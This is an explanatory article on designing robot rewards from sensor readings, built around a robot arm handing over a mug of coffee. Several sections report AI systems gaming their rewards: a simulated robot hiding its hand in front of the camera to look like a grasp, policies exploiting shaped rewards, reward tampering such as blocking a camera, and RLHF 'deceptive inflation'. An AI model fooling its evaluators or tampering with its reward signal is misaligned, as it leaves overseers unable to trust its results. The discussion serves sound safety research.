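# Specifying robot rewards from sensor readings in unstructured settings with people

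## What a reward function is and where a robot gets one

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A robot tries actions, a program turns what happened into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm changes the robot's behaviour to increase the total reward on later attempts. People don't have to specify the robot's movements, but they do have to specify the reward. This is hard in a home, both because the robot can measure only part of what happened and because nobody has fully written down what the person it works for wants.

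An example task for a robot arm is to carry a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop, and hand it to a person. The task is easy to describe and most people could do it without thinking, which makes it useful for showing what a reward has to contain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates nearly this scene, with a seven-jointed arm, a cup, a laptop and a person. In an older version, from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the arm brings a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while somebody sits nearby.

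### States, readings and rewards

The state is how the world is at one moment, including the angle of every joint in the arm, the positions of the mug, the laptop and the person, how full the mug is, and whether the person is ready to take it. A sensor reading is a value the robot measures itself. This arm gets images from a camera, joint angles from encoders, and the force between its fingers and the mug from a sensor in the gripper. These readings never give the whole state. Kober, Bagnell and Peters, in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, point out that even vastly different states can look much the same to a robot, so it has to estimate the state from noisy measurements and keep track of how uncertain the estimate is.

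An action is a command to the motors, such as a torque for each joint. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions based on sensor readings. Today it is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task. Here it begins when the arm lifts the mug and ends when the person has the mug, the mug is on the floor, or time runs out.

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what happened. It can pay out at every step or only once, at the end. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, describe a single score for the whole episode as the standard choice in many robot applications. In either case the learning algorithm looks for the policy π with the largest expected discounted reward:

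J(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states, R is the reward function, and E is the average over random outcomes, such as whether the fingers slip or a person leans forward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The choice of γ can change which behaviour the algorithm favours. Suppose the only reward is one point for a completed handover. With γ = 0.99, a handover at step 100 is worth 0.37 points and a handover at step 200 is worth 0.13, so the algorithm will favour a fast arm even though the reward does not mention speed. With γ = 0.9, the handover at step 100 is worth less than 0.00003 points, and almost any small reward available sooner outweighs it. Kober and colleagues note that engineers have to tune γ by hand, and that a low value can produce short-sighted policies and even unstable control.

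During training, the robot repeatedly runs episodes, and the algorithm identifies which actions tended to come before high total rewards and makes those actions more likely. This doesn't require any notion of what coffee is or why a laptop should stay dry. If R omits something and nothing in R correlates with it, training neither encourages nor discourages it.

### From a simulator to a kitchen

Textbooks write the reward as R(s), a function of the state. A simulator can compute it that way because the computer's memory holds the coordinates of the mug and the laptop, and one line of code gives the distance between them. A robot in a kitchen has no such list of coordinates. A kitchen is an unstructured setting, a place that nobody has arranged or instrumented for the robot and where objects, layout and people vary.

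Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) observed in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that most successful experiments until then had depended on laboratory equipment to define rewards, measure the true state and reset the scene after each attempt. To learn outside the laboratory, a robot must work from its own raw sensor data, get its reward from that same data, and manage without a person to reset the scene. The researchers called getting rewards this way "exceptionally difficult for all but the simplest tasks", because a reward that concerns a particular object requires the robot to perceive that object.

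In their simulated test, a three-fingered hand had to move an object to a target position. With resets, and with the object's position supplied to the policy, the algorithm needed about 200,000 samples when the reward came from the object's true position and about 700,000 when it came from a classifier trained on examples of the finished task.

In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe several ways their own laboratories got around the problem. For a door-opening task, the team attached a motion sensor that measured the angles of the door and its handle. For a walking robot, a motion-capture system measured speed. In a block-sorting task, the robot held the target cube in its other hand, so the cube's position could be supplied during training. A grasping project used only the gripper's own encoder and a comparison of camera images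 with and without the object to decide whether the robot had picked something up.

Only the last of these tricks would work in a stranger's kitchen. Someone could put markers on one laptop and one mug, but not on every mug in the cupboard and every visitor, and a kitchen with markers on everything would no longer be an unstructured setting.

Recent work still shows a gap between simulator state and camera images. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation on 75 manipulation tasks, each split into steps with their own rewards. The policies scored 58.8% on average when rules over the simulator's exact state decided that a step was complete, and 49.0% when a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) decided from camera images. The rewards within each step used simulator state in both conditions, so this difference probably understates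 what a robot loses when it has only cameras. For liquids the order reversed, with 39.5% for the rules and 51.9% for the camera, and cloth and other soft objects showed a smaller reversal. It is hard to write a rule over thousands of simulated particles that decides when a pour is complete, whereas a picture may show it at once. These two categories hold only six of the 75 tasks, so the reversal is suggestive at most, but it is relevant to a robot handling coffee.

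*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three sources of reward in practice: formulas over measured quantities, judgments fitted to examples, and large pretrained models that either write reward code or score images directly. To show the limits of formulas, it notes that a program can compute the distance between objects from their positions but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness. In the case of the mug and laptop, their positions are enough to compute the distance between them, but not to tell whether a few drops landed on the keyboard.

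On real robots, much of this is still manual. Lee and colleagues write that people typically either label episodes by hand or tune brittle hand-written rules through long trial and error. The field is moving towards learned evaluators that take in a video and an instruction, return a judgment, and can be shared across many tasks. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 such methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. These methods' outputs are all called rewards, but they mean different things. One evaluator returns the probability that the task is done, another a percentage of progress, and another a judgment of which of two attempts was better.

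### Features and weights

It is hard to define a reward directly on raw sensor readings. A camera image is a grid of millions of numbers, and no single number shows that something is too close to the laptop. Engineers therefore use the readings to compute features, which are quantities that a reward may depend on. Merker and colleagues use four features for the coffee scene, and each places different requirements on a real arm.

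| Feature | Computation in the simulation | What a real arm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to person | Horizontal distance from gripper to person | Joint angles, and a camera that finds a person who may move |
| Distance to laptop | Horizontal distance from gripper to laptop | Joint angles, and a camera that recognises the laptop |
| Height above table | Vertical distance from gripper to table | Joint angles, and the height of the table |
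| Tilt of the mug | How closely the gripper's upright axis lines up with true vertical | Joint angles, if the mug has not turned in the grip |

None of the four uses gripper force, which is useful at other moments because it helps show whether the arm is still holding anything and whether the person has begun to take the mug. No feature in the table detects spilled coffee. Tilt comes closest, but a level mug can still spill if the arm stops abruptly. Some readings therefore fit a good episode and a bad one equally well.

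The simplest way to turn features into a reward is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of k feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. A positive weight rewards more of a feature, a negative weight penalizes it, and a weight of zero means the feature does not affect the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, based their method for learning from an expert's example on this linear form. The form is still widely used. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of systems in which language models write reward code, most of the resulting functions are weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjust the coefficients.

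The weights, which no sensor can measure, can determine whether the arm carries hot coffee over the laptop. Suppose it has two routes to the person, equal in length, height and tilt, with every distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The direct route passes over the laptop, with an average distance of 0.1 from it and 0.8 from the person. The detour averages 0.7 from the laptop and 0.4 from the person. If the weights are 0.6 for the laptop and 0.3 for the person, the direct route scores 0.30 per step and the detour scores 0.54, so the robot takes the detour. If the two weights are swapped, the direct route scores 0.51 and the detour 0.45, so the robot takes the direct route even though its measurements are the same.

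The linear form has a convenient mathematical property as well. Because the weights are constants, they come out of the average:

J(π) = w·E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ] = w·μ(π)

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the feature expectations of the policy. It is a list of k numbers, one discounted total per feature, and the policy's score depends only on these numbers and the weights. With the four features above, two policies with the same four totals get the same score whatever the weights are, even if one spills and the other does not. This also makes it easier to learn the reward from people, because only a handful of weights are unknown.

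"Linear" refers only to the weights. The features can be as complicated as the designer likes, and handing over a mug requires this flexibility. In the simulation of Merker and colleagues, every motion has a start and an end fixed in advance, and the reward only compares routes between them. An arm that hands over a mug must eventually come close to the person. If the reward were only a positive weight on distance to the person, the best policy would be never to reach them. So the designer has to add a feature for the completed handover, or let the distance feature apply only until the person reaches out.

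### The reward somebody meant and the reward somebody wrote

The intended reward is the reward function that would express what the person wants. In the linear form it has weights w*, which the robot never observes and the person often could not list. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could write down a specific reward function for "driving well", with its trade-offs between speed, following distance, pedestrians and lanes. Preferences also differ between people and, as Losey and colleagues note, can change from one task to the next and even from day to day. Someone on a video call may want the mug kept well clear of the laptop and care little how long that takes.

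The proxy reward is the function that an engineer wrote or an algorithm learned to stand in for the intended reward during training. A policy can score well on the proxy while treating the person badly. In one simulated care task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

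A simulator does not close this gap, because it supplies the exact position of the mug but reveals no more about w* than the kitchen does.

Reinforcement learning usually treats the proxy as a fixed target, in which R defines the task and the robot tries to maximize J(π). The robot can instead treat the reward as an estimate, holding a probability distribution over possible weights, P(w | evidence), and updating it as evidence arrives. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats even a reward function that a designer has written out as an observation about the intended reward, and that function's meaning depends on the situations the designer had in mind.

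Suppose the arm is carrying the mug high above the table and the person pushes it down. An arm with a fixed reward treats the push as a disturbance. It gives way while the hand is on it and, as Losey and colleagues describe for the standard controllers of the time, returns to its planned path once the person lets go. An arm that estimates its reward uses the push as evidence about the weight on height, so it revises that weight and carries the mug lower for the rest of the way. To do this, it needs a model of how people's pushes relate to their wishes, which a robot with a fixed reward doesn't need. Losey and colleagues include the person's weights in the state, as a hidden part that the robot has to infer from what it can measure.

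## Finding out whether the readings can settle success

A robot arm that updates its reward weights after being pushed still computes every feature from its own sensor readings. If those readings are the same in a successful episode and a failed one, better weights will not help. It is therefore worth checking whether the readings can distinguish success from failure before writing a reward or collecting examples to learn one.

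### Two outcomes, one reading

In state s, the robot gets readings o(s), and the intended reward is R*(s). Suppose the person is holding the mug in state s₁, so R*(s₁) = 1, and the mug is on the floor in state s₂, so R*(s₂) = 0. Suppose also that the readings are the same in both states, so o(s₁) = o(s₂). The robot has to compute its reward as some function f of the readings, so f(o(s₁)) = f(o(s₂)), and that number is wrong in at least one of the two states.

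This holds both for a formula that an engineer wrote and for a detector that a neural network learned from a million labelled videos. More data only improves the guess about which of the two states is more common.

Suppose a robot hands a person a mug, and its reward depends only on the load on the gripper. The load falls to zero both when the person takes the mug and when the mug slips and drops. If engineers watch a hundred releases and count ten drops, the best guess from load alone is that the person took the mug every time, and that guess is wrong 10% of the time.

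An error rate of 10% describes only the policy the engineers watched, and training changes the policy. Suppose training makes the arm open its fingers sooner and drops rise to 40%. Every release still earns one point before discounting, so that reward does not change, and nothing in the robot's records shows the extra drops. Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, a release at step 100 earns 0.37 points and a release at step 80 earns 0.45, so training favours the earlier release. If only mugs that reached the person counted, the score would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.27.

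Real readings are noisy and seldom match exactly. If the readings from two outcomes overlap most of the time, any function of those readings will misclassify some outcomes. The error rate again depends on how often the policy produces each outcome.

The same ambiguity arises a moment earlier in a handover, when the robot has to decide whether to let go. A popular rule, used in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), is to open the gripper once a wrist sensor measures a pull of 3 newtons. Another common rule is to let go when the sensor detects an upward pull. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, point out that an accidental touch from below gives the same force signal.

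### Memory and touch

A reward based only on the latest reading ignores the evidence in earlier ones. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They noted that where readings show only part of the state, the reward could depend on the whole sequence of readings. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, give the formal reason. Two histories can end in the same reading but imply different things about the state, and a reward based only on that reading cannot distinguish them. They replace the single reading with a belief b(s), the probability of each state given the history so far, and use the average reward under that belief, Σ b(s)R(s).

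Suppose a steady pull comes before 95% of releases in which the person takes the mug and 20% of those in which it drops. If 10% of releases are drops, the chance of a drop is 2% after a pull and 64% without one. Guessing "taken" after a pull and "dropped" otherwise is wrong in 6.5% of releases, compared with 10% when using load alone. If drops rise to 40%, the error rates are 11% with this rule and 40% with load alone. This assumes the two pull percentages don't change, but a policy trained on the new reward might well learn to let go at the slightest tug.

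To use memory, the robot has to compute a belief, which requires a model of how states change and what readings they produce. Zolnouri and Cayci show that errors in a learned model pass into the belief, can build up over time, and end up in the learned reward. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that long histories are also awkward to use while the task is still running. A single score at the end of the episode avoids much of this difficulty because it can be assigned later. Three seconds after the release, for example, the camera may well show the mug in somebody's hand or on the floor.

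Touch supplies evidence that a camera misses. In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for a humanoid robot that uses both hands to pass a box to a person. The first policy used the current forces at the fingertips, and the second used a summary of the last 0.9 seconds of those forces. On ten recorded handovers that included shakes, taps and pushes in the wrong direction, the first policy crossed the threshold for letting go 51 times and the second 3 times. Ten recordings make a small test, though the difference is large. The sensors also needed rest and recalibration, so the team paused for about a minute and a half between sets of five episodes while collecting demonstrations.

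The robot can also act to get the readings it needs. In Li and colleagues' handover system, the arm moves the object slightly up and down and measures the resistance. A firm grasp resists in both directions, while an accidental touch resists in only one. The gripper opens when the robot is 99% confident that the person can bear half the object's weight and can push with half a newton either way. In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, the method succeeded in 97.5% of handovers, over 30% better than two simpler rules, one of which opened the gripper when the load fell. A strong sideways push can still produce a wrong result, and the movements would have to be very small for a full mug of coffee.

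A robot may be unable to measure some useful forces, such as how hard a person grips an object during a handover. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023) includes the grip forces of both partners in handovers between people, and suggests learning to estimate such quantities from those the robot can measure. The estimate may be very good on average, but it depends only on the robot's readings, so two handovers with the same readings will get the same estimate even if the person's grip differs.

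### More viewpoints, and the hand in front of the camera

A fixed camera flattens a three-dimensional scene, so many different scenes can produce nearly the same picture. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Human evaluators watched clips from one camera and chose the better ones, and the algorithm fitted a reward to their choices. The robot ended up holding its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators.

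The simulator stored the exact positions of the hand and the object throughout, but the reward came from evaluators who saw only the picture. They approved pictures of the hand hovering in front of the object, so the algorithm made that behaviour more common. This did not require anything like a plan to fool them. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. A second camera at the side would probably also have worked. Either fix lets evaluators tell apart the two outcomes that someone happened to notice looked the same, but does not address any other pairs that look alike.

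### Sensors in the room

Engineers can also put sensors in the environment, like the motion capture and the door sensor in the earlier experiments that Zhu and colleagues describe. A door sensor works very well because the reward depends on the door's angle, but it measures only that angle on that one door. To detect coffee spilled on a laptop, someone would have to fit a moisture sensor to every laptop the arm might pass.

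The other options Zhu and colleagues list are hand-made rules over pixels and a complete vision system that detects the relevant objects. They call many of these solutions "manual and tedious". Both also rely on camera images, which may not show whether the robot succeeded.

A robot needs its reward only while it is learning, so a partial solution is to train the arm in a laboratory kitchen full of instruments and sell it without them. This is reasonable when the failure to be measured is a drop or a spill. But once the arm is in somebody's home, it cannot score its own episodes, so it can't keep learning from its own results and may not detect that its policy works much worse with a new kind of mug.

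### Comfort, intention and consent

No instrument of this kind shows whether the person was comfortable, meant to take the mug, or agreed to have a robot arm near their face. Marra and colleagues measured comfort with a questionnaire. They also relied on participants to identify intention in the training data. Participants said aloud when they began a genuine pull, and a human operator released the box about a second later. The policy then learned to predict that moment from forces and images.

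Zolnouri and Cayci likewise put people's beliefs, goals and feelings in the hidden part of the state. Sensors can pick up signs of them, such as a flinch or a raised hand, but the signs are ambiguous. Someone may flinch because the mug is hot, and someone else may take a mug they don't want because that is the easiest way to make the robot's arm move away. The forces in the second case could exactly match those of a welcome handover. A robot learns about people's beliefs, goals and feelings mainly from what they say and do.

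### Goals about readings and goals about the world

"Make the gripper load fall to zero after reaching the person" is a goal about readings. It can stand in for a goal about the world, "get the coffee to the person", as long as handing over the mug is the only practical way to bring the load to zero. Arbital's *Environmental goals* states this condition using the example of a person who presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on a plate. The arrangement works until the machine has an easier way to get the button pressed, such as using a fake apricot.

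In the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) consider a system meant to put food in a room. It is trained on signals from a camera, a scale and a person with a button. An object that looks and weighs like a sandwich satisfies all three, so the training data can't distinguish providing a sandwich from producing such an object. Taylor and colleagues doubt that increasingly elaborate sensors will solve this for highly capable systems, which might fool them all at once. The objection is weaker for a robot arm on a kitchen table, which has few ways to affect its sensors, so one more camera may be enough.

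Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define one version of the problem more narrowly. By their definition, a machine tampers with the reward's input when it changes how the readings relate to the facts that matter, beyond the range its designers intended. Taping a picture over a camera's lens counts as tampering, but turning the camera usually doesn't. A dropped mug involves no tampering, because the load sensor works as it always did and the reward is given for the wrong thing. Most of their examples are hypothetical, and they wrote that the learning systems of the time were mostly not capable of serious tampering.

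They examine two remedies. One is to base the reward on the whole history of readings and actions. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward that the robot receives only for following that policy. This proves that a solution is possible, but it has little practical use because anyone who could write that reward could more easily program the policy directly.

The other remedy is to reward the robot's belief about the state. Suppose the arm turns its camera away just before each release. If it were rewarded for images without a mug on the floor, it would still receive the full reward. An accurate belief would account for where the camera was pointing and still give some probability to a drop, so the arm would gain nothing by hiding the floor. This works only if the program that computes the reward interprets the belief correctly and the readings at least sometimes reveal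 how the task is going. Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that a belief cannot contain what the history of readings and actions never revealed. If the arm has only a load sensor, its belief after a release is still 90% that the mug was taken and 10% that it was dropped.

Taylor and colleagues suggest learning features that predict future readings. A sandwich and a photograph of one may look the same now, but the views will differ once the camera moves. The system would then score a state s by its closeness to a state g in which people have made sure there is a sandwich:

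U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖²

Here φ is the learned list of features. The method fails if the system can feed itself false readings indefinitely, because its future readings then match too. Taylor and colleagues propose requiring the features to change slowly, so that switching to false readings would count against the system, but they had not worked this out formally. Arbital proposes a toy experiment, which nobody had run at the time of writing, in which a machine's range of actions widens step by step and easier ways to earn the reward keep appearing.

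Everitt and colleagues make a point that matters for ordinary robot design. When the policy and the reward share a camera, the policy benefits from a clear picture, so training gives it some incentive to keep the view open. A separate ceiling camera that feeds only the reward adds a useful viewpoint, but the policy doesn't use its images and so lacks that incentive. Anyone who installs one should check whether the arm blocks its view.

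### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When the reward comes from people's judgments, the relevant readings are what the evaluators saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare episodes and an algorithm fits a reward to their choices. In the paper's model, an evaluator sees observations, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the episode with the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary training then finds the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

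When each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to evaluators without being best provably has at least one of two faults. Deceptive inflation means that evaluators overestimate the policy more than they would the truly best one, and that it looks better to them as a result. Overjustification means that the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Neither definition requires intent.

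Deceptive inflation and overjustification can both happen with the mug. Suppose an evaluator watches through a camera behind the arm, and the arm hides a quick release but not a slow one. A handover is worth 1 and a drop 0. The slow release succeeds 95% of the time and loses 0.1 for the delay, so it is worth 0.85. Deceptive inflation occurs if the evaluator assumes that 90% of hidden releases succeed when 40% of the mugs actually drop. Training then selects the quick release because it appears to be worth 0.9, although its real value is 0.6. Overjustification occurs if the quick release really succeeds 95% of the time but the evaluator assumes 50%. Training then selects the slow release, even though the quick one is worth 0.95.

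Lang and colleagues show that working out what evaluators believe and correcting for it helps, but can leave an ambiguity that no amount of feedback removes. In the mug example, the evaluator's choices about hidden releases reveal only an average, 0.9 times the value of a handover plus 0.1 times the value of a drop. This average is 0.9 if a handover is worth 1 and a drop 0, but also if a handover is worth 0 and a drop 9, which would make the robot throw mugs on the floor. Clips that show a drop in plain view would rule out the second pair of values.

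Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated evaluators in four small settings. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training that used the evaluators' true beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that where no ambiguity remains, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. It is harder to find out what evaluators believe in the first place, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a kitchen. They therefore suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the features that matter to the reward, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a theory that uses beliefs about features.

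Later work has also tried to show evaluators more. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators judged a language model that advises shoppers. A model trained on immediate feedback misdescribed a product's features. In one example, a model whose evaluators saw part of the later outcome stopped doing this but still left out information about the other products, which the evaluators had not seen either. Waiting a few seconds to judge a handover has the same weakness, because that may be long enough to see whether the mug dropped but not whether the laptop is wet.

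*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to search the full record of a language agent's actions for deception, while a separate verifier checks what the monitor flags. This reduced deception in the paper's tests. But a robot's full record contains only its commands and readings, so a monitor will not find a spill that no sensor registered, even if a person in the room may have seen it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) models this kind of situation, where a person and an assistant each observe only part of the state.

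### A check to make before writing the reward

The check starts with a list of pairs of outcomes that might give the robot the same readings, where the person would want one outcome but not the other. Four pairs for the mug show the range.

| Wanted | Unwanted | Readings that may match | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person takes the mug | Mug drops | Gripper load | A camera image a few seconds later |
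| Person has a firm grip | Person brushes the mug from below | Upward force at the wrist | Small probing movements |
| Laptop stays dry | A few drops land on the keyboard | Joint angles, distant camera image | A close image, or a lid on the mug |
| Person wanted the coffee | Person took it to get rid of the arm | Forces, images of the hand | Asking |

Next, engineers can stage both outcomes of each pair where that is safe. For example, they can drop an unbreakable mug twenty times, hand it over twenty times, and test whether a simple classifier can sort recordings it was not trained on. If it does no better than chance, the readings probably do not distinguish the two outcomes. If it sorts them well, that is weaker evidence that the readings do distinguish them, because staged drops may look different from the ones a trained policy will produce.

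For each pair that fails, there are three options. Adding a sensor works for physical facts, such as whether an object was dropped, if the sensor can go wherever the robot goes. Asking a person works for comfort and intention, but people will not always answer. In *SAIL*, Short, Allevato and Thomaz put a robot arm in the atrium of a university building, where it moved a block into a bowl and tipped it out again. Over six sessions of up to an hour, passers-by labelled 163 of its 496 actions, about a third. The researchers used those labels to train a model that told success from failure using the robot's low-level sensor data, so the robot could then judge some actions without asking. This works only for outcomes that the robot's sensors can distinguish.

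The third option is to narrow the task until the bad outcome cannot happen or no longer matters. The arm could carry only mugs with lids, or set the coffee on a tray and leave the person to pick it up. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, the wide base of the gripper kept the object from falling out, so the simple 3-newton rule could not cause a drop. Dropping a term from the reward is different because it does not prevent the outcome the term penalized. Christiano and colleagues removed a standard penalty on large motor torques because evaluators cannot see torque in a video. This made sense in a simulator, but a person standing next to a real arm may care a lot about how hard it can push.

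The list needs to be reviewed again after training, because a new policy can produce outcomes that nobody thought to pair. For instance, an arm rewarded for an empty gripper may start setting the mug down on the laptop.

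## Writing success as a formula

When sensor readings can distinguish success from failure, an engineer can write the reward by hand. The engineer usually starts with a yes-or-no test of success, adds terms that guide the robot before it first succeeds, and then chooses weights to balance the terms.

### A success test for the mug

For the coffee task, let S equal 1 if an episode meets all five conditions below, and 0 if it fails any of them.

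| Condition | Threshold | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| The mug stays level until release | Tilt under 15° throughout | Joint angles |
| A hand is at the mug on release | Within 8 cm | Camera |
| The gripper no longer carries the mug | Load under 0.5 N (a full mug weighs about 6 N) | Gripper force |
| The person still has the mug 3 seconds later | Mug within 8 cm of a hand and at least 5 cm above the table | Camera |
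| The handover doesn't take too long | Under 30 seconds | Clock |

The check after 3 seconds catches drops that gripper load alone would miss. No condition detects a little coffee spilled on the keyboard, so S can equal 1 for an episode that the person would call a failure. The thresholds also depend on the mug and how full it is. At a tilt of 15°, coffee rises about 1 cm up one side of a mug 8 cm wide, so it stays in if the mug is filled to 2 cm below the brim but can spill if the mug is nearly full.

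### Rewards before the first success

A reward consisting only of S is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and may run thousands of episodes without a handover. Those episodes all score 0, so the algorithm gets no information about which came closer to one. A dense reward is nonzero at most steps. This often speeds up learning, but it can change which behaviour scores best.

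Suppose an engineer gives the arm 10 points for S = 1, plus 1 point for every second the mug is within 30 cm of the person's hand. A prompt handover earns about 11 points. An arm that holds the mug just out of reach for 20 seconds before handing it over earns 30, so training favours making the person wait. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version of this loophole, in which a machine moves in circles to collect reward for progress and never reaches its goal.

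Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The engineer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that scores how promising a state is. The reward for a step from state s to state s′ then gets an extra term:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the mug, Φ could be 5 × (1 − d), where d is the distance in metres from the mug to the person's hand. With γ = 1 for simplicity, moving the mug from 0.8 m to 0.1 m away raises Φ from 1 to 4.5 and earns 3.5 points. Moving it back loses 3.5 points, and keeping it at the same distance earns nothing.

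Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that such terms leave the best policy unchanged. Over an episode of T steps, the extra terms add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. If the engineer sets Φ to 0 at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy has no influence on the starting state, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The cancellation also works if Φ uses a noisy camera estimate of the distance.

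Designers can easily forget to set the final potential to 0. In this example, setting it to 0 subtracts 4.5 points when an episode ends with the mug 10 cm from the hand. Without that subtraction, an arm that carries the mug to the person and drops it scores 3.5 points more than one that stays put. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a badly chosen Φ can still slow learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

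Designers often add terms without any such guarantee. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. The reward in one paper penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the eight shaping papers they studied closely, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. They recommend that a reward measure outcomes and that any hints about how to achieve them go in a separate shaping term.

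### One weight, two tables

S gives the same score to a route over the laptop and a route around it. An engineer might therefore score an episode as

10·S − 2·L − w·T

where L is the length of the mug's path in metres and T is the number of seconds the mug spends within 10 cm of the laptop, measured horizontally. The weight w is in points per second, and the engineer starts with 1.5. Staying put scores 0.

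The engineer first tests the arm at a desk where the person works on the laptop. Every handover there follows a 1 m path and keeps the mug near the laptop for 5 seconds. The arm then moves to a dining table, where the laptop lies between the arm and the person. The direct route is 0.8 m long and keeps the mug near the laptop for 2 seconds, while the detour is 2.5 m long and avoids the laptop.

| Behaviour | Score with w = 1.5 | Score with w = 2 |
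|---|---|---|
| Desk: hand over the mug | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Desk: stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Dining table: go over the laptop | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Dining table: go around it | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With a weight of w = 1.5, the arm delivers coffee at the desk but carries it over the laptop at the dining table. With w = 2, the arm avoids the laptop but no longer delivers coffee at the desk. No value of w works in both places, because delivering coffee at the desk requires a weight below 1.6 and avoiding the laptop at the dining table requires one above 1.7.

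Giving 20 points for a handover, with w = 2, would fix both. But if the arm is then moved to a narrow counter, where the only route is 1 m long and spends 6 seconds over the open laptop, the trip scores 6 points instead of the −1 it scored with the original weights. The arm therefore makes the trip, even if the person would rather it waited. The underlying problem is that the feature T counts time beside the laptop the same as time above it. Counting only the time directly above the laptop would remove the conflict between the desk and the dining table, but it would miss a mug carried 1 cm outside the laptop's edge. Another option is to design a separate reward for each environment, which *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compares with designing one reward for all of them.

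Weights on rare disasters are especially hard to judge by intuition. Knox and colleagues suggest checking them by comparing a gamble with a safe alternative. Suppose a close-up camera can detect coffee on the keyboard. An episode with a spill scores −20, a clean delivery scores 5 and staying put scores 0. If q is the probability of a spill, delivering coffee and staying put have equal expected reward when 5(1 − q) = 20q, or q = 20%. This reward favours delivering coffee even if one trip in six ends in a spill. For the two options to be equal at one spill in a thousand trips, a spill would have to score about −5,000.

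When the team applied this kind of check to nine published driving rewards, seven gave a higher total to a trip that crashed halfway than to a car that stayed parked. All nine would rank driving above staying parked even for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

Lenient crash penalties have a practical purpose, because an unskilled policy crashes so often that a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

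### How designers choose rewards in practice

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. A reward tuned like this may suit only the algorithm and the cases used to tune it.

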